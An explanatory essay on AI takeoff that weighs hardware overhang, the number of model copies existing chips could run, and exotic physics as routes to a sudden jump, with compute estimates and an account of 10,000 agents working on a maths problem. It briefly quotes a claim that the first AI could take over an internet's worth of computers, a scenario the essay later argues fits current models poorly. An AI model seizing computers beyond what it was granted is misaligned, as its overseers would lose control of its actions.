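# Could unused hardware or exotic physics make AI progress jump?

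## What counts as a sudden jump, and what are the two arguments for one?

The ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on how much computation goes into it and how well its software uses that computation. Researchers have increased both for decades, mostly in small steps. Some writers expect a sudden jump, in which AI becomes much more capable almost at once, and two of their arguments concern hardware. The argument from hardware overhang is that large amounts of computing hardware may already be available, so a new AI could multiply or grow powerful as soon as somebody writes the right software. The argument from exotic physics is that some physical effect that ordinary chips do not deliberately use could make computation far more powerful than it is today.

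Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, gives reasons a jump on the way there would matter. A jump could give one party a decisive advantage over everyone else, or make a single deployment enormously important. Gradual progress would at least let people learn from weaker systems first.

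### Jumps, speed and calendar time

AI Impacts offers a measurable definition of a sudden jump, which it calls a discontinuity: one advance pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of earlier progress that would have brought the same improvement. In the group's example, the playing strength of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a bit more than five years' worth of progress at earlier rates, based on records from the SSDF, a Swedish association that tests the programs against one another.

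The size of a year's progress varies greatly between fields. Ten years of progress at once is a thousandfold gain if a measure doubles every year, but only about 22% if it improves by 2% a year, which hardly anybody outside the field would notice. Conversely, if a measure doubles every six months, a fivefold improvement overnight is little more than one year of progress.

AI Impacts acknowledges that deciding what the past trend predicts also takes judgement, and it excludes measures that don't suit the method. For example, the first scooter of a new brand took the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress in a day. The exclusion matters for AI because anyone can define a new measure that was zero until recently.

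Two other things are often mistaken for a discontinuity. One is fast, smooth growth. Suppose a score has doubled every year. If one new system multiplies it by 32, that is a discontinuity worth five years of progress at the earlier rate. If the doubling time instead shrinks gradually from twelve months to eleven, then ten, and eventually one, the score ends up rising about four-thousandfold a year. That would feel explosive to anyone living through it, but no single system scores above the trend that led up to it. AI Impacts makes the same point about an intelligence explosion, the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so strictly there would be no discontinuity, though from a human point of view it could look much like one.

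How long a transition takes is a separate question from whether the trend breaks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it by how long it takes. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary, describes a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A two-year transition could continue a curve that was already steep, or it could follow a single large jump. So evidence that technologies rarely jump is weak evidence against rapid AI progress, and rapid progress by itself is weak evidence of a jump.

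### Counting computation

The usual unit of AI computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, in effect a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. AI uses computation at two main stages. In training, developers feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to get answers.

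Training a model costs far more than running it once. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Andy Jones, 2020) roughly estimated the computing cost of training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released that year, at about $5 million, and the cost of running it at about a dollar per 500 pages of text.

The performance a developer can get from a given amount of computation depends on software. Algorithmic efficiency concerns how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Suppose a developer trains a model for 29 days on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, for a total of about 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with a fifth of the computation, a fivefold improvement in algorithmic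 efficiency. If the developer uses the new method and doubles the physical computation to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new run's effective compute is 10²⁶ FLOP, with the first run as the reference date. Effective compute has therefore grown by one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

The doubling required more chips or more time on them, but the factor of five came from software. In principle, every suitable chip became five times as useful for this kind of training as soon as the method spread. The conversion is rough, since a method may help large runs more than small ones, but it shows why someone might think existing hardware has unused capability.

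### Where "overhang" came from

An early use of the term comes from an argument about timing. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a forecast that Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and others had made in various forms. They predicted that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become cheap within several decades and that the software for human-level AI would follow within about two more decades, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

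The argument is weakest at the step from cheap hardware to working software. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), his account of the talk, Anders Sandberg notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He and Carl Shulman then asked what would follow under each of the two views of what was holding progress back.

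If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the biggest affordable computer can just about run it. Little computing power will be left for more copies, so running many more will require new machines. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving for years beyond what such an AI needs. When the missing ideas come, there will be a "hardware overhang", meaning enough spare computing power to run many copies immediately, or faster and larger versions. The transition should therefore be relatively gradual if human-level AI arrives early and abrupt if it arrives late. This argument doesn't establish which obstacle is the real one.

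The wording varied after that. The blog post *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, on a "massive hardware overhang". Tallinn added that the first AI would also find an internet's worth of computers to take over. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, used "computing overhang" instead. So did *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), by Muehlhauser and Bostrom, which described AIs copied across cheap hardware until they outnumber people.

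*Superintelligence*, from the same year, uses the term "hardware overhang". According to *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's summary of a later chapter, faster hardware progress would mean a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and therefore a faster intelligence explosion. Sandberg was using the term four years before the book, though contributors to later forum discussions, including *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), refer back to the book for it.

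### Four things people mean by it

The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* (2023) reported that researchers were using several definitions of the term, and advised them to avoid it or define it every time. At least four meanings are in use, and they lead to different predictions.

The older of the two arguments concerns the number of copies of an AI system that can be run. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. The number of systems, or the speed at which they run, can then jump even if none is more intelligent than the first. Whether this happens depends on the cost of inference and on how much of the world's hardware its owners can switch to the new program.

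A different claim is that better software could produce a much more capable system on existing hardware. One participant in the 2019 thread understood the overhang argument to be that, if software holds AGI back more than hardware does, a conceptual insight could cause a discontinuity as people suddenly work out how to use the machines they have. A commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* gave a more specific version, in which developers are one or a few easily found insights away from building AGI with much less computation than the largest training runs to date.

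Several people consulted for the post took "hardware overhang" to mean that the world already has enough hardware for human-level AI. The author objected that with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, and perhaps would have been enough long ago. This version of the claim is true but useless, so a claim worth testing has to name a level of software and give some reason to think researchers will reach it soon.

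A halt to large training runs might also create an overhang, called a pause overhang. If governments or companies stop these runs while chip factories keep working, hardware accumulates, and developers can train much larger models than before when the halt ends. This requires no new insight, only the removal of the rule that held progress back. It fits well with the definition that *Taboo “compute overhang”* tentatively preferred, under which an overhang exists to the extent that "the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up".

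In Jones's 2020 post, the unused resource was money. GPT-3's computation cost $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent, by Jones's very rough estimate, $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. A company that saw the commercial value of such models could spend a billion dollars or more on a version a hundred times larger, and Jones thought projects of that size might be only months away. This meaning differs from the others because much of the hardware did not yet exist. The post lists hardware supply among the obstacles. GPT-3's hardware was worth about 1% of what the chip maker Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so several companies each scaling up a hundredfold could exhaust the supply.

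The term "hardware overhang" is best kept for existing computing hardware that could quickly raise AI capability or the number of AI systems once software or rules allow it. That covers running more copies of a system, improving software and ending a pause. Unspent money can also produce a steep rise, but firms must first turn it into chips, buildings and power supplies, so the speed of the rise depends on how fast they can build them.

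### The grades of exotic physics

The physics argument starts with the fact that every computation is a physical process. Nearly all chips today use CMOS, a transistor technology that represents bits as voltages and switches them on and off, but this uses only a small part of what matter can do. If another physical effect could do the same computations with far less time or energy, and someone could quickly build working machines that use it, AI might leap ahead without waiting for ordinary chips to improve. How plausible this is depends greatly on the effect.

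Some candidates rest on undisputed physics. Reversible computing avoids erasing information, so it could in principle release less heat than the Landauer limit, the minimum that erasing a bit must produce. Thermodynamic computing uses random thermal motion, for instance to draw random samples, while ordinary chips use energy to suppress it. Quantum computing makes quantum states interfere with one another, which for certain problems takes far fewer steps than any known ordinary method. Transistors also depend on quantum mechanics, but they don't count as exotic because ordinary chips don't use interference among many quantum bits.

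A more speculative idea is to exploit effects in ordinary electronics that designers treat as a nuisance. Wires act as weak radio aerials, neighbouring circuits disturb each other, heat alters the timing of transistors, and manufacturing leaves small differences between chips. Engineers leave safety margins so that these effects don't change the result. An AI, or an automated search through possible designs, might ignore the engineers' conventions and find a use for the effects.

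The most speculative proposals rely on effects that nobody has shown to exist. One specific example is a device that stores and manipulates numbers with unlimited precision. A more open-ended proposal is that a mind much better at physics than any human might discover something people have missed. Nobody can refute that idea outright, but it comes with no estimate of how large the gain would be or when it would happen.

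These possibilities are uncertain for different reasons. The physics of reversible and quantum machines is sound, but it is unclear whether they suit the calculations AI needs and how long they would take to build at scale. People already have the hardware that produces electrical side effects, but exploiting them may not gain much. For undiscovered physics, there is no effect to assess yet.

The two arguments also need different evidence. To judge a hardware overhang, one needs to know how many AI chips exist, what they are already doing, how much computation a new system would take to train and run, and how quickly software improves. To judge exotic physics, one needs laboratory demonstrations, theoretical limits and the record of turning new devices into products. With one exception, either argument could succeed while the other fails. Idle processors would be no reason to expect quantum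 computers to train better models, and proof that physics permits a millionfold gain in energy efficiency would not increase the number of machines in data centres. The exception is new software that draws extra computing power from side effects in chips already installed, and even then somebody would have to show the effect before counting the chips.

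## How many copies of a new AI could existing hardware run?

In the oldest version of the overhang argument, many copies of a new AI run as soon as it exists. The first copies could run on the computers that trained it, which are free once training ends.

The effect would depend on the number of copies. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum post, describes the extremes. If an AGI needs a lot of computing power to run, only a few copies can exist at first and the world barely changes. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce.

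### From the cost of training to a number of copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. Let N be the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which comes to 2N FLOP. During training, after the model predicts a token, the computer also works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes roughly another 4N FLOP. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

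Running the finished model costs only the 2N. The computation that trained the model could therefore process

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens,

or three times as many tokens as the model saw in training. The size of the model drops out, because a larger model costs more to run but also took proportionally more computation to train.

Suppose D is 15 trillion tokens and training took 100 days. In another 100 days the same cluster could process 45 trillion tokens. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so that is about 5.2 million tokens a second. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses 35 tokens a second as a rough minimum speed that users find acceptable. Dividing 5.2 million by 35 gives about 150,000 copies.

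The number of copies rises with more training data, a shorter training run or slower copies. A developer who wants to finish the same job in 50 days needs twice the hardware and can then run 300,000 copies. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* quotes a similar 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They thought that anyone able to train a frontier system could then run "probably hundreds of thousands of copies", each producing about ten words a second. Ten words is about 13 tokens, and at that speed the example above gives roughly 390,000 copies. Eth and Davidson expected the figure to reach many millions within a few years as AI systems grew. Since N cancels, that growth has to come from the extra data used to train larger models, or from doing more computation in the same number of days.

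Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates how many human workers a copy is equivalent to in two ways. The first compares how fast they think. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. A copy writing 35 tokens a second around the clock produces 3 million tokens a day, so on this measure it does the thinking of a dozen people. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to do a job. On software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full working day. On that measure one copy does the work of 0.4 to 4 people, and the 150,000 copies are equivalent to between 57,000 and 570,000 workers, for the tasks the model can do at all.

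Epoch AI applied both conversions to all the hardware on which OpenAI was then running its models. This was about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or the peak FLOP/s of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The result was about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides the available computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, gives only about 100,000. Because estimates of the size of an AI workforce depend heavily on the conversion method, the rest of this section mostly counts copies. A copy is a running session that writes 35 tokens a second.

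### Why a working cluster supports fewer copies

The 3D rule holds only if chips do as much useful arithmetic when running a model as when training it, and they usually do less. Epoch AI assumed that inference uses 5% to 30% of a chip's peak speed. If training had used 40%, the estimate of 150,000 copies would fall to between about 19,000 and 110,000.

Much of the loss comes from memory. A chip must fetch each parameter before using it, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, limits how quickly it can do so. In an example from Epoch AI, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that anyone can download. Its trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them all takes about 0.9 milliseconds. During training, or when a model processes a long prompt,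 the chips can use each fetched parameter on thousands of tokens at once. But when a model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so a single copy needs a new fetch for every token and leaves the arithmetic circuits almost idle.

Operators get around this by running hundreds of copies in step, all using the same fetched parameters. The copies share one stored model and differ only in their conversations. Epoch AI calculated that, for requests in which the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000, a rack's total output rises until it serves about 870 copies. After that, the rack's arithmetic speed limits output, and adding more copies only slows each of them down.

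This arrangement works less well with long contexts. The context is all the text that a model has to take into account, including what it has written so far. The rack stores intermediate results for every token in the context and has to read them back each time the copy writes another token. That takes about 280 megabytes of reading per new token for a context of about 8,500 tokens, and over 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Copies can't share these reads because each has its own context. Longer contexts also require more arithmetic per new token, so with a context of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 copies instead of 870.

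A model also uses capacity to read its input, which the simple calculation treats as available for writing. Kimi K2.6 activates only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the 2N rule gives 64 billion FLOP per token. The rack's peak speed is 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the low numerical precision Epoch AI assumed, enough for about 11 million tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimate is 400,000 output tokens a second, about 28 times lower. Most of the gap arises because the model reads eight tokens for every one it writes, so it processes nine tokens per output token. The remaining factor of about three comes from the extra arithmetic for context, from memory and from ordinary inefficiency.

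To get the 400,000 figure, Epoch AI built an idealised model, which gave 640,000, and then adjusted the model to match 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version that seems to have the same architecture. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The largest tests used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the estimate is partly an extrapolation. The figure already allows for speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

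### How many copies worldwide?

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell chips (GB200s and GB300s), which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second these chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Dividing that total by 35 tokens a second per copy gives the number of copies.

| Tokens read and written per request | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips | Simultaneous copies |
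|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | about 14 million |

The number of copies of a model that the same chips can run varies fortyfold, depending only on how much each copy has to read. The lower rows are probably the relevant ones for an AI that does a person's job, because an agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) builds up a large context of files, instructions and earlier attempts. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of how well hardware runs such agents, reports that long-context work now dominates the traffic of companies that run models commercially.

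On the other hand, 14 million may be too low for such agents. Epoch AI assumed that the model rereads its whole context for every request. Real agents return to the same task many times, and the rack can keep the intermediate results from the previous turn. Quilici and colleagues report that over 95% of lookups in the *AgentX* data find these results already stored. That saves most of the rereading, though the rack still needs memory to hold the results and bandwidth to read them for every new token.

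Kimi K2.6 is also smaller than the best models. When Epoch AI made the estimate, in May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as GPT-5 had been the previous August. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for its newer GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guessed that about half of OpenAI's price was profit, while Moonshot charged little more than its costs. That would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to run and lower the range to between 4 million and 150 million copies. Including the other 60% of the world's AI hardware would roughly double those numbers.

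Using projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run. They calculate tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the most capable current models, or about 1.9 billion based on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running day and night, the agents based on the most capable models would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

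These figures are all for specialised chips in data centres. The older image of an AI spreading to every computer on the internet fits models of this kind poorly. A gaming graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes at most, so a 500-gigabyte model would have to be split across many of them, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a rack. Smaller models do run on home computers, but a new system at the limit of what is possible probably won't be small.

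### How much of this hardware is free?

The figures in the table hold only if every chip is taken off its current work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates who was using the chips. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI hardware equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If installation takes three to six months, the equivalent of about 12 to 16 million were operating. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably a million or more, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total and Meta about a tenth, but each seems to have used only about half of its share for frontier AI work. Together, the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

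Most of the other half was already in use, so it doesn't count as an overhang. Among its users and uses, Epoch AI lists smaller AI companies, firms running freely available models, and systems for images, sound, biology and robotics. A large part goes to recommender systems, the software that chooses posts and adverts. Outside estimates suggest these took about half of Meta's AI hardware in mid-2025. A new AI could use these chips only if their owners gave up something else.

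The effect would be more sudden if the hardware were idle than if it were occupied. An idle chip adds a new worker at almost no cost. With an occupied chip, the gain is the value of the new AI's work minus the value of the work it replaces, and somebody has to agree to the change. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and Google rents out much of its own to other firms. A developer with a new model would have to outbid existing customers, wait for their contracts to end, and adapt its software to several makes of chip.

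A new AI might well earn enough to outbid the current users of chips. 80,000 Hours estimates that a chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and suggests that one doing the work of a skilled employee could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Few recommender systems could match that. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year for the two. Colossus 1 alone was about 2% of all the AI hardware operating at the end of 2025, so large blocks of occupied or underused hardware can change hands when a buyer is willing to pay enough.

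Theoretical spare capacity has been shrinking. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI models worldwide were processing around 5 billion tokens a second, counting both input and output, and found that the Blackwell chips alone could have handled this traffic with a model like Kimi K2.6, at least with short and medium contexts. In practice there is less slack, because developers use roughly half of their chips for training and research, and many customers want larger models. The number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, was also growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a tenfold surplus would be gone in a little over two years.

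The tenfold figure is a weak measure of demand, since nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from small, cheap models, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while raw computing speed had grown only 2.6 times. Better memory and faster links between chips, which FLOP/s doesn't measure, can account for such a gap. The growth in capacity was faster than the 3.4 times expected in May, but still well short of tenfold. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, demand for AI chips was still outstripping supply in November.

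In Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), software engineer Steve Newman describes the same change as a move from surplus to shortage. He argues that the ingredients for rapid growth were in place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. Huge amounts of text existed in digital form, and most office work had moved onto computers. By the second quarter of 2026, that reserve was running down. AI companies were tightening usage limits and moving away from flat-rate subscriptions, and rental prices for four-year-old H100s had started to rise after years of decline.

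Old chips don't normally become more expensive, so the H100 prices are good evidence that few usable AI chips were standing idle. Newman's account of the earlier period supports the hardware overhang less than its title implies. In 2022 the world mainly had the ability to make AI chips, plus data and customers. Firms still had to build most of the hardware, which took several years. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts growth at about 3.3 times a year, or less than two hundredfold over the same period. Capacity rose very steeply by either estimate, but not through the overnight release of hardware already installed.

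### Does copying create a jump?

Even if a developer obtained all the chips it wanted, AI's total ability wouldn't necessarily jump. AI Impacts rejects two versions of the argument that it would.

According to the argument from deployment scaling, copying an AI takes almost no effort compared with developing it, so the rapid spread of the first AGI would look like a discontinuity in the world's total intelligence. AI Impacts replies that nearly all products, especially software, are expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce, yet discontinuities are rare. This is because a new product usually replaces many copies of a slightly worse one. A good new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good. Human-level software that appeared today might spread very fast because it would be so much better than what computers now do, but the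 jump would already have occurred in the quality of the software. It's hard to see how copying could introduce a jump, though it can amplify one.

The other version, which AI Impacts calls "train vs. test", is closer to the calculation above. Developers use computation to search for a good design, train a system, and run it. The search takes much more computation than a single training run, which takes much more than running one system. By the time hardware is cheap enough for the search to succeed, there should be plenty for training and far more than enough to run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts again replies that the copies would replace software that is only somewhat worse, unless the search finds a design much better than any before it. It is less confident in the reply here and says it may have missed a stronger form of the argument.

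Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how large the amplification could be. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI used about 44% of its hardware to run models. If it had stopped all training and research to run a new system that needed the same computing power per token, it could have run 2.3 times as many copies of the new system as of the old one. Taking over every other operating AI chip in the world would have multiplied that number by another seven to nine, for a total increase of about twentyfold. AI hardware was growing more than threefold a year, so a twentyfold increase equals between two and three years of ordinary growth. That would be a large jump by the standards of most technologies, but it would require one company to take over all of the world's AI hardware at once.

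Both this calculation and the audio-player example ignore the possibility that an AI worker must reach a certain standard before people can leave it to work unsupervised, whereas a slightly better audio player is only slightly more useful. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes about 5% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A small improvement at each step could therefore raise the number of copies that can do the whole job unaided from very few to many millions.

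Whether this counts as a jump depends on how much each model improves on the last. If developers release new models every few months and each is a little more reliable, the share of tasks finished rises gradually, and people use the partly reliable models along the way. The present situation looks like this. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Yet demand for these models exceeds the supply of chips to run them. A new model that met the standard would therefore arrive when the hardware was already busy running models that nearly meet it.

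### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI put a large number of copies of an AI to work on one hard task. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution to a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof, which an internal AI system found, shows that the equations can develop a singularity, a point where smooth motion breaks down, in a finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

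About 10,000 agents took part, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents had their answer about 88 hours after the first one started, and that the Lean version took another 17 hours. If all 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

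The run needed very little hardware by present standards. Ten thousand agents, each writing 35 tokens a second, produce 350,000 tokens a second. If the model needed as much hardware per token as Kimi K2.6, one rack of Blackwell chips could produce that with short contexts, and about 34 racks could with the longest contexts in the table. The unreleased model probably needed more, but even ten times as much hardware would be only about 340 racks at the longest contexts, out of the 48,000 Blackwell racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

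So hardware for a run of this size existed well before September 2026, and OpenAI could have run 10,000 copies of an older model on the same problem. OpenAI says it launched the attempt partly because of a "step change in performance of our internal model". That fits AI Impacts' reply. The model had improved, and running many copies of it produced a famous result within four days.

The evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI published no comparison with a hundred agents, or with 10,000 agents using an earlier model. There is also a dispute about how much the agents had to discover for themselves. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems with AI tools for almost a year, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. According to Willison, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt after information about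 their work had reached the company. It told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Even a rumour can save effort, because a team that hears it knows which problems are worth assigning to 10,000 agents.

Running many copies of an AI helps partly because it gives repeated chances to solve a problem. If one agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding the key idea, 1,000 independent agents have a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it, and 10,000 are almost certain to succeed. Copies of the same model aren't independent, because they have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. If the idea is beyond the model, no number of copies will help. Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones.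 A program such as Lean can do this in mathematics, but there is no such test for a business plan or a theory of history.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reviews the experiments so far and concludes that extra agents mostly add speed. They finish many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He reports that at OpenAI, tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Naam admits that he has less data than he would like and that better ways of dividing up work could change this conclusion. The Navier–Stokes result, which came out about six weeks earlier, doesn't settle the question because the agents were running a new and stronger model.

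The limit on speed is easier to state exactly. If a fraction s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, then n workers can speed the job up by at most

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n),

a formula known in computing as Amdahl's law. When 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, 100 copies finish about 17 times faster than one, and 10,000 copies about 20 times faster. A million copies would do no better than 20. A single line of thought has the same problem. At 35 tokens a second one agent can write about 11 million tokens in 88 hours, so an argument that needs 50 million tokens, each building on the last, takes more than two weeks however many other agents are available.

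This is less of a problem in mathematics than in most kinds of research, because agents can explore different approaches in parallel and never have to wait for a delivery or a laboratory. A biologist's cells take days to grow, and a new factory takes years to build. AI research falls somewhere in between. 80,000 Hours takes the prospect of millions of AI researchers seriously, but notes that few people now expect them to transform the field overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. A 100-day training run on a given cluster takes just as long however many copies are waiting for the result, and the chips running those copies could have been used to shorten it.

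## Could better software suddenly unlock the hardware that already exists?

Running more copies of an AI doesn't make any one copy more capable. The stronger version of the overhang argument is that a single missing idea could make each copy more capable, because current methods waste most of the computation they use.

Better software would cause a jump only if it brought a large gain in a few big steps. Hundreds of small improvements would make existing hardware a little more useful every month, as they already do.

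### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argued in detail for such a jump in 2025. He expects a small team with a few chips to build a system that goes from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability within two years, and possibly within a week. People in the field call this a "brain in a box in a basement".

Byrnes's case starts from the limits of language models. He thinks they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing human knowledge but leaves no clear way to go further. He doesn't expect more computation or extra training methods to change this. For example, he thinks language models will never, without human help, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, as groups of people have done.

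He then argues that a much better learning algorithm must exist, because the human brain uses one. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same algorithm. The brain's design must fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also specifies the rest of the body. That design has changed little since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated, yet people have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found yet.

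Byrnes's next premise is a guess that one gaming graphics card could run such an algorithm at human level and human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022.

Finally, Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. By his account, the 2025 forecast *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. He gives a low figure because he thinks a brain-like system can't copy human knowledge the way a language model does. It has to learn nearly everything for itself, so by the time it can do anything useful, its developers have solved most of the problem. He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took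 a lot of work, but going far beyond that took little more.

If all of this is right, AI progress could jump without AI improving itself. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the system, and the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies. Byrnes guessed that the new method was 5 to 25 years away.

### How much computation does a brain use?

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a way to check the hardware premise. One of its methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain takes 10¹³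 to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and saw less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

A single H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain. At that rate, a person's brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times as much.

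Byrnes's figure is lower still, at a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. Spread over a billion seconds, that is 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training would take 58 days and cost about $28,000 if a chip costs $2 an hour. With Carlsmith's central estimate, the same ten chips would need about eight years, so the job would suit a company with thousands of chips. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, training would take 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much as GPT-4.

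So a team in a basement could do it only if the brain's computation is near the low end of the range. The more general claim that existing hardware is sufficient is much more likely to be true. 100,000 chips could perform even 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, and several companies have more chips than that.

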